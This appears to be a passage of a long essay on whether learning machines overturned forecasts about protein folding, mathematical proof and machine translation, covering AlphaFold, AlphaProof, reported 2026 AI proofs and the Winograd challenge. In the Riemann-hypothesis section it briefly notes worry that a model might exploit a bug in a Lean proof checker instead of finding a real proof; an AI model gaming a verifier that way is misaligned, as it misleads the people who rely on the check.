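The program relies on what its network learned in training instead of trying out millions of shapes and comparing their energies. DeepMind trained the network on the roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had deposited in a public archive since the 1970s. Related sequences also replace part of the search, because evolution has in effect tested huge numbers of mutations and kept the ones that left the protein working. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy fell substantially when the program had fewer than about 30 related sequences to use.

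AlphaFold 2 solved protein structure prediction mainly by learning from data that biologists had spent half a century collecting. It hardly searched through possible shapes, whereas programs mastered chess by combining search with hand-written knowledge, and Go by combining search with a learned guide.

### What remains difficult

*CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* (2025) reports that predictors in the 2024 round got the overall fold of every single-protein target right. It calls the problem "nearly solved" for single domains, the compact units that make up larger proteins. Predictors still had trouble with irregular stretches and with proteins that change shape when they bind to another chain.

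The organisers' page for the latest round, CASP (2026), credits deep learning with a further large improvement in 2022, for complexes of several proteins, but sees signs of a plateau in 2024. They therefore chose targets for 2026 that the new methods predict badly:

- Complexes of the immune system, such as an antibody attached to its target, which they call "a major failure area".
- Proteins with small molecules attached, which matter for designing drugs.
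- RNA and DNA, for which deep learning in 2024 was usually no better than older methods, and both failed badly without a similar known structure.
- Proteins that take several shapes, proteins that sit in cell membranes, and very large complexes.
- Proteins with few known relatives, including many from viruses.

Several of these are to be expected from how AlphaFold works. An antibody develops within one person's body over days or weeks, so it has no long shared history with its target that could leave matching changes in both.

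The 2026 results came out at a conference in Rome at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, written for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a joint team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin won several first places, including for single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs to produce many candidate structures, then scores them and picks the best. Search has thus returned in a limited form, as a choice among the outputs of trained networks. The rankings compare teams and don't measure accuracy, so immune complexes may still be difficult to predict despite the team's first place.

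General-purpose AI models have also begun to predict structures. In *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 12 coding agents wrote their own programs to predict targets from the 2024 contest, without using specialised neural networks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 56.9 on CASP's scale when it could use databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it could not. Agents came close to AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's 2024 system, when the database contained a close match, but scored less than half as much when it did not. Rosetta's energy was barely better than guessing for picking the better of two attempts by the same agent. This is consistent with its success at recognising true structures, because here it mostly had to rank two wrong ones.

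How the agents manage without AlphaFold is not yet clear. Ouyang argues in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that they mostly remember. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) gave models the beginnings of little-studied bacterial proteins. The latest Claude models could predict the next amino acid, but not after he shuffled the sequence. They could also predict it for proteins that first became public after the models were trained. Learned regularities in protein sequences, which AlphaFold also depends on, can explain that result, but simple memorising can't.

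### Predicting a shape and explaining how it forms

In 1997, Karplus distinguished the problem of predicting a protein's final structure from that of explaining how the chain folds into it. A complete explanation of folding would also give the structure, but the structure can be predicted correctly without one. AlphaFold 2 outputs the final structure, and its repeated internal updates do not show how a real chain moves.

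It may still have learned some of the chemistry. Wendler (2026) and co-authors studied ESMFold, a similar program that uses a language model trained on protein sequences instead of aligned sequences of related proteins. They recorded internal values while the program processed a protein with a hairpin bend, copied them in while it processed a spiral-shaped protein, and checked whether the output acquired a hairpin. Copying the values for single amino acids had this effect in the early layers, and copying the values for pairs had it in the later ones. The program first spreads chemical properties such as charge into its table of pairs, then works out distances and contacts. This is more than looking up a stored shape, although these are the steps of a calculation, not the steps by which a molecule folds.

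Proteins that switch between two shapes are a harder test of what such programs have learned, because one sequence has two correct structures. Researchers used versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3 to make more than 280,000 predictions for these proteins. Even among those that were probably in the training data, the programs succeeded for only 35%, and some of the successes came from memorised structures. Chemistry World reports that the biologist Lauren Porter and her colleagues consider AlphaFold unlikely to discover many new shape-switching proteins. Brenda Rubenstein of Brown University welcomed the study but would not "bet too staunchly" against machine learning, since her own team has used these programs successfully on difficult structures.

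Scientists still rely on laboratory experiments and on simulations like those run on Anton to study how a protein folds. The simulations follow every atom from the loose chain to the finished protein, but they remain practical mainly for small proteins that fold quickly.

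## Can computation find proofs that were thought to need insight?

A mathematical proof should both establish that a statement is true and let a reader see why, two jobs that are separate in protein prediction. In principle, a computer could find a proof by search alone, because a formal proof is a finite string of symbols and a program can check whether each line follows from the earlier ones. The program could list every string in order of length, check each, and eventually reach a proof of any statement that has one. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon called this the British Museum algorithm, because it seemed about as sensible as having monkeys at typewriters reproduce the museum's books. The number of strings grows so quickly with length that the method is useless in practice, and people have argued since the 1950s about what must replace it.

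### The Logic Theorist against a plain algorithm

Newell, Shaw and Simon's Logic Theorist used rules of thumb to work backwards from the theorem it had to prove. It looked for an axiom or earlier theorem that would give the result in one step, preferring those that resembled the goal, and treated whatever was still missing as a new problem. It proved 38 of the 52 theorems it was tested on. Hao Wang's program, which proved all 52, instead took apart the statement it had to prove, such as "if p implies q, and q implies r, then p implies r."

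1. To prove an "if … then" statement, it assumes the first part and tries to prove the second. This leaves three assumptions (p implies q, q implies r, and p) and the goal r.
2. "p implies q" can be true in only two ways: p is false or q is true. The first contradicts the assumption p, so only the case where q is true remains.
3. "q implies r" splits in the same way. Either q is false, which is again a contradiction, or r is true, which is the goal.

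Each step removes a logical connective, so the process must end, and no step requires guessing. If a case ends without reaching either a contradiction or the goal, the statement is not a theorem.

Wang's success depended on insight already built into his mechanical method. In the 1930s, Gerhard Gentzen and other logicians had worked out how to arrange proofs so that the form of a statement determines the next step. Their discovery removed most of the search, as the colour argument did for the chequerboard.

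It also fully applies only to the simplest logic. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide every statement once the logic includes "for all" and "there exists", which nearly all mathematics uses. Dreyfus grouped proofs of this harder kind with chess and Go, as tasks he thought could be programmed only to a small extent.

Others were more hopeful. Herbert Gelernter of IBM had written a program that proved theorems of school geometry. It also worked backwards, but it had a diagram of the figure and dropped any intermediate claim that was false in the diagram. In 1960 he wrote that hardly an expert would dispute that "machines will be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years hence". On a generous reading he was only three years out. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer search to disprove a conjecture of Euler's about sums of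 fifth powers:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

But that was a counterexample that two people had programmed a computer to search for. If Gelernter meant that programs would prove general statements about numbers, he was wrong by about sixty years.

### Gödel's theorem and the four-colour map

The best-known argument that no computer can match a mathematician comes from Roger Penrose, whose institute published the locked chess position described earlier. He presented it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and the philosopher J. R. Lucas had published a version in 1961. The argument starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Let F be any consistent set of axioms and rules that a computer could apply and that covers basic arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. If F could prove G, then G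 would be false, and Gödel showed that F would then be inconsistent. So F cannot prove G, and G is true.

Penrose then supposes that some program F could establish everything that mathematicians can. He argues that mathematicians can see that their own methods are sound, so they can see that F is consistent and therefore that G is true. But F cannot prove G, so mathematicians can do something that F cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

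The standard reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave in 1960, is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true. F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, someone has to know that F is consistent, and a program that matched every mathematician would be far too complicated for anyone to tell whether it was. Mathematicians have also sincerely believed in inconsistent systems, as Gottlob Frege did until Bertrand Russell pointed out the contradiction in a letter in 1902. Penrose answered that people can correct such mistakes, and that he meant only what they can establish beyond doubt on reflection. This doesn't answer the objection, because someone could reflect perfectly and still not recognise the program that describes their own reflections.

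Even if the argument were sound, it would have little bearing on ordinary mathematics. Nearly all the theorems that mathematicians prove follow from the standard axioms of set theory, so a machine restricted to those axioms could in principle prove them too, despite Gödel's theorem. The practical obstacle was the number of possible proofs the machine would have to search through.

People raised a different kind of objection when a computer did help to prove something. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They showed, largely by hand, that if any map needed five colours, the smallest such map would contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer then spent more than a thousand hours checking that, for each arrangement, the map could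 be shrunk and a four-colouring of the smaller map turned into a four-colouring of the original. The smaller map would need only four colours, so the original would too, which contradicts the assumption that it needs five. Therefore no map needs five colours.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians must be able to survey a proof, and that the computer proof of the four-color theorem made the theorem depend on something like an experiment. The mathematician Paul Halmos compared the computer to an oracle and complained that he had learned almost nothing from the proof. In 2005 Georges Gonthier addressed the worry about reliability by writing out the whole argument in a language that a small, well-tested program could check. This did not answer Halmos's complaint, because the proof still consisted of a list of cases. Neither he nor Tymoczko had claimed that computers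 would never settle open problems. Halmos's objection was about understanding, and others have since raised it in much the same form.

### Two successes for bulk search

Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. The first widely celebrated case came in October 1996, seven months before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins had asked whether a certain equation, together with two obvious ones about the order and grouping of terms, was enough to generate all of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". The equation is

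n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

where + means "or" and n means "not". Alfred Tarski, one of the leading logicians of the century, had failed to find out, as had several of his students. William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory gave the problem to his program EQP, which combined equations it already had to get new ones and discarded any that grew too long. After about eight days it had a proof that the answer is yes.

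The proof was short enough for people to read, and they later simplified it. Steve Winker had shortened the search in the 1980s by showing that the answer would be yes if the equations implied a certain much weaker condition, which EQP later derived.

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether one can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. There are about 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour 7,825 numbers. Symmetry and rules of thumb about which numbers to colour first reduced these to just under a trillion cases, which 800 processors worked through in two days. The proof filled 200 terabytes, and a separate program checked it. Nobody has explained why the colouring first becomes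 impossible at 7,825, and there may be no explanation shorter than going through the cases.

This is about as close to brute force as successful mathematics gets, and it worked because the question is finite. There is no obvious way to apply this kind of search to a statement about infinitely many objects unless someone first reduces it to finitely many cases.

### Learning from checked proofs

Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a small program, its kernel, can verify every step. It makes a nearly ideal verifier, and it allowed DeepMind to treat proof somewhat like Go. The company's system AlphaProof took part in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, records that *Nature* published the paper on it in November 2025. DeepMind trained it in a cycle:

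1. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical writing into Lean, in many variants, which produced some 80 million formal statements.
2. For each statement, a neural network proposed next steps and estimated how much of the proof remained. A tree search modelled on AlphaZero's followed the promising steps.
3. Lean rejected any step that did not follow. Whatever got through to the end was a correct proof of the statement or of its opposite.
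4. DeepMind trained the network on the successful proofs, which let it solve harder statements in the next round.

Faulty translations did little harm, since one can still prove or disprove a mistranslated problem. For each of the hardest olympiad problems, AlphaProof also generated a huge number of variants and trained on them before returning to the original. AlphaProof's design is closer to the Logic Theorist than to Wang's program, except that its rules of thumb come from training.

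AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and a companion program for geometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into the formal language Lean first, and the computation took days, as Live Science notes, while contestants have 4.5 hours for each set of three problems. A year later, Google's Gemini Deep Think solved five of that year's six problems within the time limit and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in English.

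### Forecasts since 2022

Few mathematicians had expected that so soon, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Two people who write about the risks of AI, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had put numbers on it in advance. In early 2022 Christiano recorded a probability below 8% that an AI would be capable of a gold medal by the 2025 olympiad, and Yudkowsky one above 16%. There was no money at stake, only credibility. Yudkowsky won, but at those odds the result should only double one's relative confidence in his view. Christiano had also given less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem, with a rule to pick which one that was. The rule selected problem 3 in 2024 and problem 6 in 2025, and the AI systems failed on both. (AlphaProof did solve the sixth problem in 2024, which only five contestants managed.)

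In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished maths problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. The leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who had looked at some of the hardest, said they would probably "resist AIs for several years at least". OpenAI's o3 scored about 25% a month later, and its GPT-5.2 scored about 40% on the main set in December 2025. Each problem requires a definite answer that a program can check, not a proof, so these scores do not show that a model could justify its answers. But Tao's prediction was about solving the problems, and models solved a large share of them within two years.

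Statements about research went out of date even faster. In September 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI could help an expert who was stuck but "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He was describing AI as it was then, and was probably right. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians set AI systems ten research problems to solve within days, and Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* concluded that AI was "not about to replace mathematicians". According to a post by Yudkowsky reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), forecasters in mid-November 2026 still expected an AI proof of that hypothesis in 2035, but it came within a week.

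### The proofs of 2026

The early results were modest. Scientific American reported that AI had helped to move roughly 100 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems into the "solved" column from October 2025, but that most turned out to have answers in the literature. In May 2026 OpenAI disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. In July Anthropic's Claude resolved the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939 (Fortune, 2026). On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results.

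According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI posed about 4,000 major open problems to its model and got results on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired fourteen, which is normal at the frontier of mathematics. Of the results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean.

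The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A fast method known since 1995 divides the points of a network into two groups so that the number of links between them is always at least 87.8% of the maximum possible. The new theorem implies that guaranteeing even a slightly higher percentage is NP-hard, as protein folding is in simplified models. Another proof in the release shows that L = BPL, meaning that random choices do not let a computer with very little memory solve any more problems.

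The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied a function, now called the zeta function, whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out. He thought it very likely that all the zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. If so, the usual formula for counting primes is extremely accurate. For the primes below a trillion, of which there are about 37.6 billion, it can be wrong by at most about 1.1 million. David Platt and Tim Trudgian had confirmed by computer in 2020 that the first 12 trillion zeros are on the line, but there are infinitely many, so checking individual zeros could disprove the hypothesis but not prove it.

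Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three parts. The first, by far the hardest, proves an upper limit on certain weighted sums over the primes. It builds the sums from long chains of theta lifts, operations that convert one kind of highly symmetric function into another. The second part shows that the zeta function has no nontrivial zeros to the right of the critical line, because any such zero would make one of these sums exceed the limit somewhere. The third part rules out nontrivial zeros to the left of the line, because each would have a mirror image on the right.

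Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a readable paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves that exact statement, and that several independently written checkers accept it. The last check mattered more than it would have a year earlier, because AI models had become good at finding bugs in proof checkers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes how people began to worry that a model might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof. He had just finished a checker that comes with a proof of its correctness, and it accepted the code.

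Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. This famous problem was therefore provable in one fixed formal system, and Gödel's theorem had never ruled out a machine proving it.

### Does AI mainly find counterexamples?

Two counts of recent results do not support the idea that AI depends on counterexamples more than people do. The unit distance result raises that possibility because one object is enough to disprove a general claim, so AI might be searching through candidates on a huge scale and leaving real proofs to people. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) used a list of open problems ranked by how often papers mention them. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the results that people had found over the previous decade.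 Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%. The two counts partly cover the same results, so they are not independent.

The idea also oversimplifies counterexamples. Lander and Parkin could find theirs by trying numbers. The unit distance conjecture limits how fast the number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart can grow as more points are added to a plane. No single arrangement of points could disprove it, so a person or a machine had to design arrangements for ever larger numbers of points and then prove that they break the limit.

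By djbinder's count, 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems were solved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Dreyfus's forecast about proofs held for decades until models overturned it using a different method, in which they learned from existing mathematics what to try.

### Are there new ideas in the proofs?

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for many years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, read OpenAI's proof on the night of its release. In messages that her husband reproduces in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she called the paper "so horribly written" that no one could read it without AI help, and said it mentioned earlier work without explaining how it got around known obstacles. But she also found in it "a completely new bizarre code", a way of encoding information different from the two that specialists normally use, and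 she thought people had a lot to learn from it.

In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer writes that OpenAI's model used a trick of his to solve two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative" even though he had devised their main tool. Mathematicians regularly give one another credit for seeing that a known tool fits an unexpected problem, so it would be odd to deny the model the same credit.

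Stronger evidence comes from what people have later done with an idea. According to The Decoder, human researchers adapted the main technique of the unit distance result a week after it appeared and disproved another major conjecture. A technique that also works on a new problem is more than a lucky find, although in this case people did the adapting.

The machine's share of the credit varies from case to case. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus argues that current AI could not have proved the hypothesis alone, because Alpöge steered the work for months. Alpöge did choose the approach, but he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus's argument does not apply to the October results, most of which came from a single prompt, according to a *Quanta* report summarised in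 Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. One of those results had already shown that no zero of the zeta function is more than 3/8 from Riemann's line, where the previous limit was 1/2. A mathematician quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) said that a person who had done that would have received "an instant Fields Medal".

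The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) make a more careful version of Halmos's complaint in *After Math*. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can grasp and reuse. Mathematicians used to produce both at once, because nobody could write a very long logical proof without understanding why the theorem was true. AI can now produce the first without the second, and De Toffoli and Duede hold that an answer without an intelligible proof does not solve a problem, which is partly a decision about what "solve" should mean. They were writing in September about OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, where the gap between the two kinds of proof was unusually wide. Torres describes a later paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which found that OpenAI's Lean proof followed a different argument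 from its written one.

A few days before that result, Tao (2026) had warned that an AI solution could spoil a famous problem as a source of further advances, because the theorem itself has little practical use and the value lies in what people learn on the way to proving it. In November, his *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* ranked three new results by how well people had digested them and put the Riemann hypothesis last.

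### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The Riemann proof was much longer than it needed to be, and its length made it look like the Pythagorean triples proof, a mass of detail with no idea behind it. On 25 November, five days after its release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewritten version, also made with Claude. It proves the same five theorems, stated in the same words, in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein ran it through six checkers, and all accepted it.

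Lines of code are a crude measure, since a programmer can pack more or less into each one, and an edition of the new proof meant for reading runs to 300,000 lines. Still, changing the layout alone can't shrink a proof more than two hundredfold, so most of the original must have been repetition and detours. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge told readers on social media he had gone for length partly as a joke and that most of it was probably unnecessary. The 17 million lines therefore reflect how the proof was first written down and are a poor guide to how much thought it needs.

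A shorter proof is not necessarily clearer, and both versions use much modern number theory that few people know in full. Rubinstein has been writing a guide in the style of classical number theory, with the help of three AI models. The 265-page draft of 22 November derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen simpler statements. Readers still have to rely on the Lean code for those thirteen statements.

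## Did machines have to understand language before they could use it?

No program can check a translation as conclusively as a small program can check a proof. Translators often have to work out what the writer meant, and anything they know about the world might help. From about 1960, many researchers expected that a computer would need the same knowledge to translate, transcribe speech or hold a conversation, and that nobody would be able to supply it.

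### The box in the pen

In 1951 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel became the first person to work full-time on machine translation. By the end of the decade he thought that its main goal, good translation without human help, was an illusion. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) describes a boy who looks for his toy box, finds it and is happy, and then gives the sentence to translate: "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or a playpen, so a translator into French has to choose between *stylo* and *parc*. Readers choose the playpen at once because they know that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work this out.

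Bar-Hillel was answering Warren Weaver, the American mathematician whose 1949 memorandum had done much to start the field. Weaver had suggested that the N words on either side of a word would settle its meaning if N was large enough. Bar-Hillel replied that this holds only for intelligent readers. The words around "pen" don't mention how big anything is, so a program that took in the whole paragraph, or a whole book, would still lack the fact it needed.

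His colleagues usually suggested giving the machine such facts. Bar-Hillel called this "utterly chimerical", since it would take a universal encyclopedia, and even that would not be enough. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on forever. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them. He granted that a machine might make the same inferences, but nobody had a serious proposal for getting it to make them when a person would.

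Bar-Hillel also warned against judging a program by how much ambiguity it removes. A program that cuts the possible versions of a 20-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about 80 can still leave four words with three possible translations each (3⁴ = 81), and a scientist can't rely on a sentence with four doubtful words. He expected that the last fifth of the work would take many times the effort of the rest, and that a few percent would never be done.

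In 1960 Bar-Hillel mostly limited his forecast to the foreseeable future and recommended that people correct the machine's drafts. Two years later Bar-Hillel (1962) went further and wrote that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts. Oettinger (1963) broadly agreed with his critique, and Dreyfus relied on it when he classed translation as intractable.

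### Hearing what one expects to hear

John Pierce of Bell Laboratories made a similar argument about speech in 1969, in a letter to an acoustics journal. Its abstract, which IEEE (2021) reproduces, calls general-purpose speech recognition "far away". Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, summarises the reasoning. On a noisy train, native speakers of English can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner can't, because much of what people seem to hear is a guess about what the speaker must be saying. Pierce concluded that a general speech recogniser would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. He also called the research a waste of money, and Furui recalls that Bell Laboratories stopped its speech research for several years as a result.

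### "Crude force"

In 1988 Peter Brown and his colleagues at IBM submitted a paper to COLING, a leading conference on computational linguistics, proposing to translate by statistics with very little linguistics. Way prints the anonymous review, which Brown still had on his office wall decades later, in *A critique of Statistical Machine Translation*. The reviewer said that Weaver had already suggested such an approach in 1949 and that everyone had recognised it as mistaken by 1950. The reviewer ended by writing "The crude force of computers is not science" and calling the paper beyond the scope of the conference. The organisers accepted it anyway. One researcher told Way that when Brown presented the idea at another conference that year, people shook their heads and grunted in disbelief.

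IBM had already used the method for speech. To translate a French sentence f, the program looks for the English sentence e that is most probable given f. Bayes' rule, a basic result about probabilities, gives

P(e|f) = P(e) · P(f|e) / P(f)

P(f) is the same for every English candidate, so the program can ignore it and choose the e that maximises

P(e) · P(f|e)

The first factor comes from a language model, which estimates how likely anyone is to write e in English at all. The second comes from a translation model, which estimates how likely e is to become f in French. Suppose the French sentence is "J'ai mangé un avocat", in which *avocat* can mean either an avocado or a lawyer. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

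| English candidate | P(e) | P(f\|e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| I ate an avocado | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.10 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| I ate a lawyer | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 0.08 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| I have eat an avocado | 1 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.20 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The third candidate follows the French most closely, but hardly anyone writes it. The first beats the second by a factor of about 600. The program gets this result because people write about eating avocados far more often than about eating lawyers, even though no programmer has entered the fact that people don't eat lawyers.

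IBM estimated both factors from text. For the language model, the program counted short runs of words. If "ate an" occurs 1,000 times and "avocado" follows it 20 times, the estimated probability of "avocado" after "ate an" is 2%. For the translation model, it used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which are published in English and French. If "la maison" appears opposite "the house", and "la fleur" opposite "the flower", "la" probably goes with "the", which leaves "maison" for "house". The program revised these estimates repeatedly over a huge number of sentence pairs until they barely changed.

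The method also has to search for the best English sentence, since the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. But that search would be useless without the learned probabilities, so "crude force" is a poor description of the method. The review is also hard to count as a failed forecast, because the reviewer objected that the method was not science, which could be true even if it worked well.

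For some years, statistical translation worked only moderately well. Wilks (1993), in *Developments in MT Research in the US*, judged that IBM's system had done better than many sceptics expected but had not equalled SYSTRAN, an older system based on dictionaries and hand-written rules. Knoblock (1996) describes a field still divided between those who argued that good translation requires large knowledge bases and those who argued that nobody could build them large enough, while plenty of translated text already existed. The statistical side prevailed during the following decade, to its own surprise. Church (2011), in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, recalls that he and others who revived such methods in the 1990s had wanted only "a seat at the table".

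The formula also deals with much of Pierce's problem. "Recognise speech" sounds almost the same as "wreck a nice beach", and a program can choose the first because people say it more often. The program guesses what the speaker must be saying, as Pierce thought listeners do, but it uses counts of words. In 2016 researchers at Microsoft reported a system that got 5.9% of the words wrong in recorded telephone calls, about as many as professional transcribers did. Pierce was right that a recogniser needs expectations about what people will say, but wrong that it needs a native speaker's intelligence to have them.

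### From three words to the whole page

Counting runs of three words doesn't solve Bar-Hillel's problem. In French text, "dans le parc" is far more common than "dans le stylo", partly because *parc*, the word for a playpen, also means a park. A program that relied on these counts would translate "pen" as a playpen in Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box, which is correct only by luck. It would make the same choice in "The ink was in the pen", where it is wrong. Bar-Hillel had predicted that an arbitrary procedure might handle his sentence but fail on the next example. Counting longer runs doesn't solve the problem either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words already allows 125 trillion runs of three, and most sensible ones never occur in any collection of text.

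Modern language models replace the counts with a neural network that estimates the probability of each word from all the words before it:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) · P(w₂|w₁) · … · P(wₙ|w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the word that actually comes next in each text. "Crate" and "box" occur in similar sentences, so what the network learns from one carries over to the other. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had 175 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on about 300 billion words and pieces of words. People who write about toy boxes, ink and playpens know the sizes of the objects they describe, and their sentences reflect it. A network therefore predicts those sentences better if something inside it functions as knowledge of those sizes.

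Bar-Hillel argued that translation requires knowledge of the world and that a machine could not have that knowledge. The record supports the first claim, since programs without such knowledge translated badly for half a century. For the second, he considered only two places the knowledge might come from, the text around an ambiguous word and an encyclopedia that somebody would have to write. He didn't consider that a program could extract it from billions of other sentences. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, the survey to which he attached his argument, does have a section that warns against overestimating statistics. That warning was sensible in 1960, because no computer could hold enough text to make the statistical approach worth trying.

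Today's language models translate his sentence correctly, but this proves little because textbooks have discussed it for decades. Changing the story is a better test. For example, the pen could contain ink or sheep, or the box could belong to a doll and the pen to a giant. Models usually change their translations to fit, which is hard to explain unless they have knowledge of sizes or a working substitute for it.

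Whether Bar-Hillel's 1962 forecast has failed depends a little on the languages and the kind of text. In the main annual translation contest of 2024, human judges rated the best programs level with professional translators for several pairs of languages, though the organisers said machine translation was "not solved yet". These results are enough to refute his words "will never approach". The forecast held for more than fifty years and failed when programs used a different method, learning from text.

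### Sentences that statistics should not solve

Predicting words may still not amount to knowing anything, and several researchers looked for questions that would show the difference. Hector Levesque of the University of Toronto proposed a test in 2011 and described it more fully in 2012 with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. It uses pairs of sentences called Winograd schemas, after an example by the computer scientist Terry Winograd. The best-known pair is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and the same sentence with "small" at the end. "It" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second.

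The test uses one sentence from each pair, picked at random. A shortcut such as choosing the nearest noun gives the same answer to both sentences, so it is right only half the time. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, explain that the rules also excluded pairs that word association could solve. For instance, a sentence about a racing car passing a school bus "because it was going so fast" would not qualify, because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

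The test's designers believed a program would need common sense to score well. But in February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, whose forecast about chess had failed in 1997, warned Davis by email that engineers would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that passed the test "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever".

The scores below come from Kocijan and colleagues, except the one for 2018, which is from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023).

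| Date | Test | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 60 similar pronoun problems, in the only contest ever held | 58% |
| 2018 | 285 original sentences | 57.1% |
| May 2019 | 273 of the same sentences | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | The same 273 | 90.1% |
| People | Winograd schemas | About 95% |

The 2016 test had only 60 questions, so the score is not clearly better than guessing. The programs that succeeded in 2019 were language models that researchers had trained further on similar sentences. One common method is to replace the pronoun with each noun in turn and compare the probabilities of the two versions.

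A later team found that 37 of the 273 sentences were easier than the designers intended, because simple word patterns were enough to solve them. These explain little of the success, because even if the best program got all 37 right, it must also have solved nearly 89% of the rest. A more serious problem is that the sentences were on the internet, so the models may have been trained on them. When Elazar and colleagues corrected for leaked sentences and lenient scoring in 2021, the models' scores dropped significantly.

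Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the test's designers, agreed with Hofstadter that solving the schemas doesn't demonstrate common sense. He had said so eight years before any program came close, so he wasn't changing his standard in response to their success. But he was wrong about how programs would pass, because those that did relied more on general training on text than on tricks for pronouns.

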